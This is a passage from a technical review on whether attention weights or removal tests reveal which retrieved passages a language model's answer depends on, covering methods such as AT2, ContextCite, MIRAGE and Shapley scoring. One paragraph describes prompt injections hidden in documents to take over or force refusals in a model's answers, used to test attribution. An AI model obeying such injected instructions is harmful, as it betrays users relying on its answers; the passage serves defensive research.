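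These results are about finding evidence, and a model can find evidence without using it well. Zhang and colleagues had models check claims about whole books, using only the chapters that the models' own heads had ranked highest. The heads of Llama 3.2 3B found 87.9% of the relevant chapters, and the heads of the 70-billion-parameter model found 95.5%. Yet the small model judged only 24.0% of the claims correctly, while the large one judged 76.7% correctly. The query-focused score also measures attention from the question, before the model has written anything. It can therefore show which passages the model treats as relevant, but not whether a particular answer depended on them.

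### Ranking and filtering documents

A relevance signal can be useful to search systems even if it doesn't measure dependence. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su, 2024) describes the all-heads method that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. The method places the documents before the query and adds up the attention that each document token receives from the query in every head and layer. It then repeats this with the query "N/A" and subtracts the result, which removes attention that a token would receive whatever the query, such as the large weights on punctuation.

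Chen and colleagues compared this with RankGPT, a method that asks the model to write out a ranking. With Llama 3.1 8B, attention scored 60.4 and RankGPT 52.0 on a standard measure of ranking quality, averaged over all queries. Averaged over datasets instead, the scores were much closer, at 49.1 and 48.6. With the weaker Mistral 7B, RankGPT produced a correctly formatted ranking only 34% of the time, so part of attention's advantage is that the model doesn't have to write anything.

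Attention also depends on a document's position in the input. In 2023, Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed attention sorting, which moves the documents that received the most attention to the end of the input and repeats this for several rounds. Many models attend more readily to documents placed there. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) concludes that an explicit correction for position is not enough to make the repeated rounds unnecessary. Attention can also favour documents that merely repeat common words from the question, so some later methods give those words less weight.

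In *Attention Weights as an Indicator*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how attention weights vary with document quality, position, token type and the method of adding up the weights. They used the results to rank, place and filter retrieved documents without any training, and their method outperformed the alternatives they tested.

Filtering is harder than ranking, because a ranking puts some document first even when all of them are useless. The attention weight on the first token might help, since Luo and colleagues found that it rises when the documents are irrelevant. But it stayed fairly stable whether they supplied search results 1 to 20, 41 to 60 or 81 to 100. It may therefore be more useful for recognising a set of random documents than for telling good search results from mediocre ones.

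In January 2025, researchers reported that a simple classifier trained on attention distributions distinguished relevant tokens in the context from others with more than 97% accuracy. They concluded that attention weights are a lightweight proxy for whether a model has taken up retrieved evidence. However, identifying relevant tokens doesn't show that the model used them. A classifier could recognise the Friday hours on the museum's web page as relevant to the question even if the model had learned the closing time in training. Accuracy can also overstate how well a classifier works. If only 3% of tokens are relevant, a classifier that calls every token irrelevant is right 97% of the time.

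### Heads that change from one token to the next

Zhang and colleagues used one fixed set of heads for each model. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked which heads copy at each token of an answer. Their needle was a random string of characters, so the model could not have learned it in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once.

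To compare sets of heads, Lin and colleagues divided the number of heads that two sets share by the number in at least one of them, which gives 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share none. From one token to the next, the sets of copying heads had an overlap of only 0.28, and their overlap with the 20 heads that copy most often was 0.35. A check that uses a fixed set of heads will therefore miss many of the heads that copy a given word.

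Switching off the heads that were copying at each token made Llama 3.1 8B fail almost every test. Switching off a fixed set of the same number of top-ranked heads did much less damage. Part of this difference comes from the method. Lin and colleagues let the model choose a token, identified the heads that were already attending to it, and repeated the step without those heads. They had to choose the fixed set without knowing which heads would attend to each chosen token.

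The difference was smaller in a more practical test. Lin and colleagues used five heads to decide which parts of the context a model could see while it answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer combines facts from two passages. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were exactly correct 45.6% of the time when the heads were predicted anew at each step, compared with 39.8% for fixed retrieval heads and 27.2% for random ones. In three other models, the predicted heads were ahead by less than two points, and in Llama 3.2 3B the fixed heads did better, 42.8% to 38.4%. For most of these models, a fixed set loses little accuracy on whole answers, even though it is a poor guide to single tokens.

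### Raising attention to the evidence

If attention to the evidence matters for the answer, more of it should improve answers that go wrong. Ye and colleagues tested this with a method called DySCO, which changes attention weights while the model writes. At each token it takes three steps:

1. Run the model up to its middle layers, where most retrieval heads are, and average the attention weights that the query-focused heads give to each earlier token. Blend in the averages from previous steps.
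2. Select the tokens with the highest averages until they hold 95% or 97.5% of the total, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
3. Add log β, where β is greater than 1, to the attention scores of the selected tokens in every head, and run the whole model to produce the next token.

Adding log β to a score multiplies the token's weight by β before the softmax rescales all weights to sum to 1.

On LongBench v2, a set of questions about long real documents, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by 6.7 points at 128,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 51.2%. With random heads in the first step, it still reached 47.0%, so almost half of the gain did not require retrieval heads. The choice of heads mattered more in an artificial task in which the model follows a path through a long list of links. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen3 8B solved 19% of these problems unaided, 20% with random heads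 and 33% with query-focused heads.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because Ye and colleagues changed the weights and the answers improved. But the path task also shows how a check on these heads could fail. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The total weight on the correct link fell too, but at most steps the query-focused heads still ranked that link among the top 5%. Checking only whether the right evidence ranked highly would therefore have missed many wrong steps. A check on the total weight would have detected a change, but its threshold would have to account for the input's length.

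### Attribution with Attention

None of these methods tries to predict how much less likely an answer would be without a given passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed Attribution with Attention (AT2) to do so. It is a form of context attribution, which means scoring each part of the input by its influence on a given output. They fit AT2 to a model as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 examples, each with a context, a question and the model's own answer. Take one sentence of the answer as the target.
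2. Remove each token of the context with a probability of one half, by blocking attention to it in every head, and record how likely the target sentence remains. Do this 32 times per example.
3. For the intact context, compute the attention mass that each head places on each token, averaged over the tokens of the target sentence.
4. Give each head a coefficient, and adjust the coefficients until the resulting scores predict the effects of the removals as well as possible.

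In symbols, with *m_h(i)* for the attention mass of head *h* on part *i* of the context and *θ_h* for the head's coefficient:

```
score(i)                   =  Σ_h  θ_h · m_h(i)
prediction for a removal   =  Σ score(i)   over the parts left in place
```

All coefficients start out equal, which is the same as plain averaging. Suppose there are two heads and, after fitting, their coefficients are 1 and 0.1:

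| Passage | Mass, head 1 | Mass, head 2 | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.11 |

Plain averaging ranks B first because the second head attends to it heavily. But if the answer rarely changes when the tokens this head attends to are removed, the head gets a small coefficient and A ranks first.

Fitting happens once per model and takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass, even if the system did not store the attention weights and has to recompute them.

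Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the scores by two measures. The top-k drop tests whether the parts with the highest scores really matter:

```
top-k drop  =  log Pr(answer | full input)
             − log Pr(answer | input without the k highest-scoring parts)
```

With natural logarithms, a drop of 2.3 means the answer has become ten times less likely. The second measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests the scores of all parts. Computing it involves removing many random sets of parts and, for each set, adding up the scores of the parts left in place. The measure is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer. A method that finds the five most important sentences but ranks all the others wrongly could do well on the top-k drop and badly on the linear datamodeling score.

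The tests covered news summaries and three question-answering datasets, with 400 examples from each. AT2 did better than plain averaging and gradients on both measures. It did about as well as an earlier method called ContextCite, which fits a separate linear model to ablations for each answer and needs at least 32 extra runs to do so. This was also true for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did very poorly. Averaging had worked well on some other models, so a simple attention check that works on one model may not work on another.

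The coefficients also carried over to new tasks, where those learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. On HotpotQA, answers improved more when Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores than when they selected passages by plain averaging or by 32 ablations of each answer.

They also applied AT2 to a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, scoring sentences of the reasoning by their influence on the final answer. An agent's decision may similarly depend more directly on its own notes than on a document. But a high score for a note doesn't show which document the note came from. Identifying the document requires a second attribution, with the note as the target.

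Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two weaknesses of using attention in this way. First, AT2 adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent interactions. If two retrieved passages both give the museum's closing time, removing either may change nothing while removing both changes the answer, and no pair of separate scores can express that. Second, attention reflects all the words a model might write next, not just the one it writes. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text about both. The attention weights at that point are the same whichever word it then draws, so a passage about dogs can get credit for the word "cat".

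### Following attention through the layers

AT2 uses only the attention that the answer's own tokens give to the context. It would miss much of the influence of a passage whose content first moved to another passage and reached the answer from there. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout and attention flow were meant to capture such routes. Both treat the model as a network of links between positions in successive layers. The strength of the link from position *j* to position *i* is

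```
c(i, j)  =  ½ · ( average attention weight from i to j  +  1 if i = j )
```

where the average is over all heads in the layer and the added 1 stands for what a position keeps of its own representation. Rollout multiplies the strengths along each path from a token to the answer and adds up all paths. Flow treats each strength as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from the token to the answer in total.

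Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, tested both methods against a new one that scores a token using only its best path to the answer. The new method treats each link as an electrical resistor with resistance 1/c, where c is the link's strength, so a link of strength 0.01 has a resistance of 100. The resistances along a path add up, so a single weak link gives the whole path a high resistance. A token's score is 1 divided by the lowest total resistance of any path from it to the answer.

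They used 576 prompts and four models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 448 prompts, the model had to look up a letter in an artificial list. The other 128 asked for a single word from a Wikipedia paragraph. For 12 tokens in each prompt, Jin and colleagues replaced the token with another of the same kind, measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed, and repeated this with a second replacement. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and each method's scores:

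| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one entry | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Follow two entries in turn | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Recall the first of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

RIFT's correlations with the measured changes ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, depending on the model and type of prompt. The measured changes are noisy, so no method could match them perfectly. The effects of two different replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT predicted the effect of a single replacement 77 to 96% as well as another replacement did.

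Attention flow mostly measured position. In 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models, it ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest, because an early token has many more paths to the answer. In a model with 28 layers, the token just before the answer position has 28 possible paths, and a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Most of these paths carry almost nothing, but a method that adds them up still scores early tokens higher. A check based on attention flow would therefore attribute the answer to whichever retrieved document came first.

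Much of RIFT's success comes from finding the word that holds the answer, which is an easier task. In the artificial prompts, just marking the relevant entries gave correlations of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. It did better on the Wikipedia questions, where it beat this kind of marking and reached about 0.43 among the remaining words. The prompts were short, at most 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token. These conditions favour copying in one step. In at least 94% of prompts, the best path from the token that held the answer went straight to the answer position. The study therefore provides little evidence about the indirect routes that rollout and flow were meant to capture.

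RIFT averages over all heads in a layer, which counts against the strictest version of the view that only special heads are informative. In these short lookups, finding the layer where the answer position reads the evidence was enough. The highest average attention weight in any layer, without using paths, came within 0.05 of RIFT in three of the nine sets of prompts, though it trailed by up to 0.20 in others. Averaging over both heads and layers did clearly worse than RIFT in eight of the nine.

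The AT2 and RIFT results also weaken the 2020 advice to use gradients instead of attention. Gradient × input reached correlations of only 0.18 to 0.33 on the artificial prompts, and AT2 beat a simple gradient score on every average that Cohen-Wang and colleagues report. More elaborate gradient methods might do better, but gradients are not always more faithful than attention in a language model.

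### Attention or the ablations behind it

AT2 looks like the best argument for attention, but its coefficients come from 64,000 ablated runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use ablation to define influence and to judge the results. A sceptic could say that all the evidence comes from ablation and that attention is just a low-compute way to store the findings.

That goes too far, because the information about what influenced an answer is in the attention weights. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and therefore 1,024 coefficients, which are the same for every text, so they cannot record that an answer about Neil Rackers depends on one sentence in a match report. When AT2 scores a new answer, its only information about that answer comes from the attention weights. If those weights were unrelated to influence, no choice of coefficients would make them predict it, especially on datasets that weren't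 used in the fitting.

The attention weights do carry information about use, but ablations are needed to work out how much each head should count. Plain averaging of the same weights did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. A head's attention map doesn't show whether the head deserves a large coefficient, and the pattern of coefficients differs between models. In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, while in Llama 3.1 8B they are spread more evenly.

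RIFT is stronger evidence for attention itself because it has no coefficients to fit, but interventions still helped in its discovery. Jin and colleagues had expected a measure that adds up all paths to work best. They switched to using the best path after comparing several measures with the effects of replacing tokens in an exploratory set of prompts. They then tested the same method, unchanged, on new prompts, so the result is not an accident of how they selected the measure. But without the replacements, they could not have known that attention flow was measuring position.

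It is therefore sensible to calibrate attention by ablation for each model, and to recalibrate when the model or the kind of input changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted their general coefficients on prompts of at most 10,000 characters, a few pages of text, and tested them on models with up to 8 billion parameters. An agent that reads dozens of documents over many steps is well outside that range. Any fault in the ablations also carries over into the calibration. If blocking half of the tokens makes a model behave in ways it never would with the complete text, AT2 learns to predict that behaviour too.

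## Removing the evidence as the test of use

For those who hold that only an intervention shows use, attention can at best predict what would happen if the evidence were missing.

To test whether a model's answer depends on a passage, researchers have to compare a run with the passage to a run without it. Attention weights describe only the run with the passage. The effect of removing the passage also reflects the model's whole calculation, so researchers don't have to decide which attention heads count. It includes the effect of short value vectors, which reduce what an attended passage contributes, and of indirect routes through other passages.

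### Leave-one-out

The simplest test removes one part of the input at a time. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) scores each part by how far the answer's log-probability falls when only that part is missing. This is the earlier measure of dependence, put on a logarithmic scale. The researcher gives the model the original answer again, instead of having it write a new one, and reads off the new probability of each token. If the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

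An input with 100 sentences needs 101 runs, one for the complete input and one for each removal. Liu and colleagues reduce this cost in three ways:

- They store the keys and values of the text before the removed part, which are the same in every run. In practice, this made the calculation about 1.6 times faster.
- They remove whole paragraphs first and test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered.
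- They measure the removals on a smaller model from the same family. The scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter version, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88.

Together, these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. On three question-answering datasets, no alternative was both faster and closer to the exact scores. The alternatives included attention weights summed over all heads and layers.

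The third shortcut could mislead people overseeing a large model. A small model has usually memorised less, so it may need a document that the large model could do without. Its scores would then show a dependence that the large model doesn't have. This is probably rare on ordinary questions, given the high correlations, but it would affect exactly the cases where someone wants to know whether the large model answered from memory.

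### ContextCite

Leave-one-out tests each part only with all the others in place. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many parts at once:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Keep or drop each sentence at random, with equal chances, and record the probability *p* of the original answer. Repeat this at least 32 times.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a number confined between 0 and 1.
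4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the list of sentences kept:

```
log-odds of the answer  ≈  b  +  Σ w_i     over the sentences i that were kept
```

The weight *w_i* is the score of sentence *i*. The fitting method, called Lasso, sets most weights to zero.

This method needs few runs because usually only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. For 95% of Llama 3 8B's statements, at most 11 sentences were relevant when it summarized news, and at most 6 when it answered questions about Wikipedia articles. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to find the two decisive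 sentences among 98. Their weights were 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest was 3.06.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with attention on news summaries and two question-answering datasets, using the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score. Simply averaging attention came close to ContextCite with Llama 3 8B but did quite poorly with Phi-3-mini and, later, with Phi-3.5-mini.

Both measures are based on removal, which favors ContextCite. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these two as the existing measures of whether attribution scores are faithful. The gap between the two models is more informative than ContextCite's lead, because the measures were the same for both models.

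Prompt injections are instructions hidden in a document to take control of the model's answer. They provide a test that depends less on removal, because the experimenters know what they inserted. ContextCite gave the hidden text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B, and in 90% of a small set of handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini.

ContextCite was arguably right in one of the cases counted as a failure. The attackers had inserted text into an article about Tupper Lake, in New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire, rather than to the inserted text. The model refused even when the inserted text was absent.

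### MIRAGE

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that uses removal only to find which words of the answer depend on the documents. It then uses gradients to find which document each of those words depends on.

In the first step, the model processes the same answer twice, once with all the documents and once with none. For each token, MIRAGE measures how much the two sets of next-token probabilities differ. A token counts as context-sensitive if its difference is more than one standard deviation above the average for that answer.

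Suppose the model wrote that the museum closes at "nine", and without the documents it would have written "five". The second step then calculates

```
score(j)  =  length of the gradient of [ Pr("nine") − Pr("five") ]
             with respect to the input vector of context token j
```

Both probabilities come from the run with the documents in place. The highest-scoring tokens, for example the top 5%, determine which documents MIRAGE cites.

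Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgments of short answers in five languages. MIRAGE's results matched the annotators' judgments 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% when the researchers set its threshold using 142 annotated examples. A separate 11-billion-parameter model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, matched them 84.2% of the time with machine translation into English and 68.0% without it. But the annotators judged whether documents supported the answers, so their agreement with MIRAGE is weaker evidence that it identifies the documents the answers depended on.

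In one example from Qi and colleagues, a model asked about library alarms wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. The third document says only that a code stops an alarm that has already gone off. The model's own citation and the separate checking model both attributed the sentence to this document, while MIRAGE attributed it to none. Qi and colleagues count this in MIRAGE's favour because the document doesn't support the sentence. But the model may well have misread the document, in which case the sentence did depend on it and MIRAGE missed that. Removing only the third document and measuring the probability of the sentence would test this directly.

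### Estimating every removal from a few runs

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) estimates all leave-one-out scores with a number of model calls that doesn't grow with input length. The method gives each part of the input a setting between 0, which keeps the part, and 1, which removes it. The answer's log-probability then becomes a smooth function of these settings, and the leave-one-out result for part *i* is the function's value when setting *i* is 1 and all others are 0.

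A single gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in every setting at once. Going all the way from 0 to 1 also involves higher-order terms, which describe how the effect changes along the way. Liaw and colleagues estimate these by moving all the settings together in random directions. To estimate every score to within an error *ε*, they need on the order of

```
√( log(1/ε) ) / ε     calls
```

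For an error of 0.01, this is about 215 calls, times a constant, whether the input has 1,000 parts or 100,000. The paper also proves that no method that gets the same kind of information from each call can do better by more than a constant factor. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it also computes the higher-order terms.

The guarantee requires stability, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough. Liaw and colleagues tested this on one prompt, with 12 short news items and a question about the colour of a heated coating. In Llama 3.2 1B, the terms shrank over the four orders they measured. But they calculated the exact effect of removing the item that contained the answer, and kept that item in place while estimating the effects of removing the others. The test therefore gives little information about stability when the decisive evidence is removed.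 They call it a proof of concept, and with 12 items it may be faster to do all the removals than to estimate their effects.

### Two passages with the same fact

The most serious objection to removal is that it can miss evidence the input contains twice. Suppose two retrieved web pages both give the museum's closing time, and the model gives the answer these probabilities:

| Passages in the input | Probability of the answer |
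|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.94 |
| B only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing either passage alone lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.94, so its leave-one-out score in plain probabilities is 0.01. That is below any reasonable threshold for concluding that the answer depends on the passage, although the two passages together raised the answer's probability by 0.85.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, avoids this. It adds the passages one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one contributes when it joins:

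```
Shapley(i)  =  average over all orders of
               [ Pr(answer | passages before i, and i) − Pr(answer | passages before i) ]
```

If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.94, adding 0.84. If it comes second, it adds 0.01. The average is 0.425, and B gets the same, so the two scores add up to the total increase of 0.85.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) scores retrieved documents in this way for each token of an answer. The exact calculation needs one run for every subset of documents, so 6 documents need 64 runs and 20 need more than a million. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) samples the orders and uses a trained model to estimate the value of each set of sentences. This saves computation but makes the scores depend on how well the trained model imitates the language model.

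ContextCite does better than leave-one-out in this example because some of its random subsets contain neither passage. A linear fit to the four cases gives A and B equal, large weights. But the fit predicts a probability of 0.83 with one passage and 0.27 with neither, while the actual values are 0.94 and 0.10. It misses them because, like AT2, it adds up separate scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking the fit on removals that were not used to produce it.

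With more copies, ContextCite fails in the same way as leave-one-out. If ten passages give the closing time, a random half of the context lacks all ten only once in 1,024 tries, so 32 runs have about a 3% chance of including such a case. Without one, the data contain almost no sign that the passages matter.

Real documents often repeat facts. For questions about long reports, papers and slides, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for places outside the annotated evidence that state the same fact. They found at least one for 19.5% of the questions in their main sample from one benchmark, and for 54% of questions about financial reports.

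They then covered the evidence with grey boxes and asked four models again, using only questions whose supporting fact appeared more than once in the input. Of the answers that had been correct, 76% to 94% stayed correct with the annotated evidence covered, but only 20% to 53% did with every copy covered. Covering every copy, but not the annotated evidence alone, made 41% to 56% of them wrong. These shares come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect was large in all four.

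Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite with 128 removals. When the fact had copies, the annotated passage scored about a third as much as it did without them. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage does when it is the only source, so the total credit was roughly right even though no single passage stood out.

The score of 0.01 for passage A is correct in one respect, because deleting A alone would change almost nothing. That score shows whether A can be safely deleted, but testing whether the answer came from the documents at all requires removing both passages. The Shapley value of 0.425 is a fair way to share credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of a deletion, since no actual removal changes the probability by that amount.

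### What removal does to the rest of the text

Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example with three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. If this changes the model's answer, the second sentence gets credit for a change that comes partly from misreading the third.

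Removal also makes the input shorter, which can affect the answer by itself. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared two ways of shortening long test inputs for three Claude models and GPT-5.5. Cutting text regardless of content significantly lowered scores in all eight combinations of model and main benchmark, but cutting the same amount while sparing the relevant text did not. The loss in these tests therefore came from missing evidence, not from the shorter input. To check this for a particular answer, one can remove an equal amount of irrelevant text as a control. Yuan and colleagues found that covering random lines of the same total area had much less effect than covering the copies.

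The researcher also has to choose how to remove the text. Deleting it moves everything after it to an earlier position, which can change how the model uses those later passages. Replacing it with a placeholder such as "[masked]" leaves a visible gap, which may itself affect the model's output. Liaw and colleagues block attention to the removed tokens in every head and layer, from all positions. This is equivalent to deleting the tokens while keeping all the others in their original positions. Blocking attention only from the answer's tokens would be a weaker test, because information from the removed passage could still reach the answer through later passages.

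After any of these removals, the model shifts the attention it gave the missing text elsewhere. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) therefore distinguishes two tests. One recomputes the attention weights after changing the input, so the model can turn to other evidence. The other keeps the original weights and changes only the content they carry. In the museum example, a model that had read only passage A could switch to B in the first test but not in the second. The second test comes closer to showing what the model used in the original run, although it makes the model operate in a way it never normally does.

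### How to divide the text

Removal scores also depend on how much text the researcher removes at a time. If passages A and B are in the same document, removing the whole document gives a score of 0.85, while removing either passage alone gives a score of 0.01.

For most text, it seems to matter less whether sentences are removed together or one at a time. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences. ContextCite predicted the effects of removing single words less accurately than those of removing sentences, possibly because words depend more on one another.

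The results also depend on how much of the answer is compared at once. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well different scores show whether an answer came from the documents or from memory, using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the context at the disputed token gave 0.79. The same comparison over the whole sentence gave 0.67 to 0.70, and scores for removing single passages gave 0.59 to 0.67. Most words in a sentence are easy to predict with or without the documents, so including them probably dilutes the difference. MIRAGE's first step has an advantage here because it also compares single tokens.

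Earlier sentences in an answer can also hide its dependence on a source. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, removing the source for his birth year may not affect the second sentence, because the first still gives the year. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this as a weakness of ContextCite. An agent that writes long notes before acting would often have this problem, since its notes would still contain what it had read in the removed document.

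Dividing a document into smaller pieces also takes more compute. The Wikipedia articles in one of ContextCite's datasets averaged 166 sentences and went up to 872, so exact leave-one-out would need up to 873 runs for a single answer. Even ContextCite's 32 runs are a lot for a system that has to check every step of an agent's work.

### Comparing methods fairly

Removal can also mislead when researchers use it to compare attention with other methods. One existing test treats each word's score as the probability of keeping that word, and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. Huang and Chan point out that this test favors methods with higher scores overall, because they keep more words. On film reviews, attention kept an average of 17 words, while random scores kept an average of 80. The random scores ranked second of eight methods, at 0.132, while attention got 0.052.

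Huang and Chan's correction, first published in January 2026, raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. For example, two words scored 0.64 and 0.36 have an average of 0.5. Taking square roots changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7, and keeps their order the same. They then repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95%.

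They tested attention from the last layer on five datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. When the test kept the high-scoring words, attention averaged 0.493 in Llama and 0.461 in Mistral, close to the best method's 0.505 and 0.467. Random scores averaged 0.427 and 0.365. So attention's large deficit under the old test came mostly from how many words each method kept.

When the test removed the high-scoring words instead, attention did no better than random on average in one model (0.768 against 0.779) and barely better in the other (0.507 against 0.499). The first average is misleading because one dataset dominates it, and attention beat random scores on three of the five datasets. Still, attention was clearly weaker in this test than in the one that kept the high-scoring words. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since keeping one good piece of evidence can preserve an answer even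 when removing it would leave enough other evidence for the same answer. No method was best throughout, and most beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words.

### Removal as a standard for attention

Removal is much better at showing that an answer depended on a passage than at showing that it didn't. If removing a passage makes the answer far less likely, and removing an equal amount of irrelevant text doesn't, the answer depended on the passage. A grounding check that reported the passage as unused because it received little attention was wrong. If nothing changes, the model may not have used the passage, or the same fact may have been available from other text or learned in training.

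Someone who finds high attention on a passage but a low removal score should therefore look for other copies of the fact before concluding that the attention was misleading. Yuan and colleagues tried to automate this by having a model search for the copies and then covering all of them. In three models, this closed 78% of the gap between covering one passage and covering every copy that annotators had found. The search still missed many copies in complete documents, so a low score after such a search is stronger evidence, though not proof, that the answer didn't depend on the fact.

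If A and B state the same fact, removing A, B or both can't show which one the model read, as Yuan and colleagues point out, so even a perfect search would leave that question open. Attention may be more useful here, because in any given run a head that copies the closing time has to take it from somewhere. Another option is to change the fact in one passage. If page A now gives eight o'clock, page B still gives nine and the model answers "eight", it probably took the answer from A. But the model now has to choose between two conflicting pages, which it didn't have to do when it gave its original answer.

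## Do the passages a model attends to match the ones its answer needs?

The three views disagree about cases where the passage that gets the most attention is not the one whose removal most affects the answer. Sceptics expect such mismatches, defenders of attention expect most of them to disappear once researchers examine the right attention heads, and people who rely on removal count attention as wrong in every such case. A fair test needs inputs for which researchers know in advance what evidence the answer requires.

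### A test with known evidence

Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, built such inputs from records, each of which stores a value under a key. The context has 32 blocks of eight tokens, with one record in each block, and a question at the end asks about one key. Allchin trained small transformers, with 10.7 million parameters, on a mixture of tasks that included these:

- Unique record: only one record has the key.
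- Overwritten record: several records have the key, and the last one is correct.
- Chain: the record for the key gives a second key, the record for that key gives a third, and the record for the third key holds the value.
- Count: the answer is the number of records that belong to a certain family.

To remove a block, Allchin masked attention to its tokens in every layer, from every position outside the block. On the unique-record task, removing the record with the key changed the answer in 98% of the examples the model had solved, while removing a random other record never changed it. Overwriting records with filler gave the same result as masking them in all 200 examples Allchin checked, so the finding isn't specific to masking.

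On this task, the block that received the most attention at the position where the model gives its answer was the needed one in 99% of solved examples, even though the measure combined all heads and layers. The task was about as easy for attention as it can be, because nothing else in the context matched the question.

### Attended but not needed

For overwritten records, Allchin took the smallest set of blocks that together held 90% of the attention at the answer position. This set always included at least one outdated record in all five models, which differed only in their random starting values. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because the set contained 13 to 15 of the 32 blocks, and a random set of that size would include at least one of two outdated records about 70% of the time.

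The three most attended blocks included an outdated record in 70 to 99% of examples, depending on the model, compared with 18% by chance. According to the removal test, only about 1.5 blocks per example mattered to the answer.

Finding the latest version of a fact requires comparing the versions, so it makes sense for the models to read outdated records. Allchin concludes that attention retrieves every record with the right key and that later layers decide which one is current. If so, high attention would show that a record was a candidate, but not whether the model later rejected it.

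Allchin repeated the test on pretrained language models, using records such as "The code for NARO is 4821", some of which updated earlier ones. Each context had 16 records, two of them outdated versions of the fact in question. The third column of the table shows how often at least one outdated record received more attention than the current one. The last column leaves out examples in which an outdated record came first in the context and so received extra attention because of the attention sink.

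| Model | Correct answers | Outdated record ahead | Outdated record ahead, sink cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99% | 58% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 43% | 29% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 100% | 72% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 45% | not measured |

With two outdated records and one current one, a random ranking would put an outdated record first 67% of the time. Attention in the two Qwen models therefore favoured the current record, though not reliably, while attention in Yi barely distinguished it from the outdated ones. Removing the current record changed every correct answer in all four models, while removing a random record changed at most 5%.

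The table also shows that attention to an outdated record doesn't reveal whether that record made the answer wrong. Yi attended to outdated records the most but always answered correctly, while Gemma attended to them less and often gave the outdated value. When Allchin left only the current record visible, Gemma answered all 150 test questions correctly, so the outdated records had been affecting its answers.

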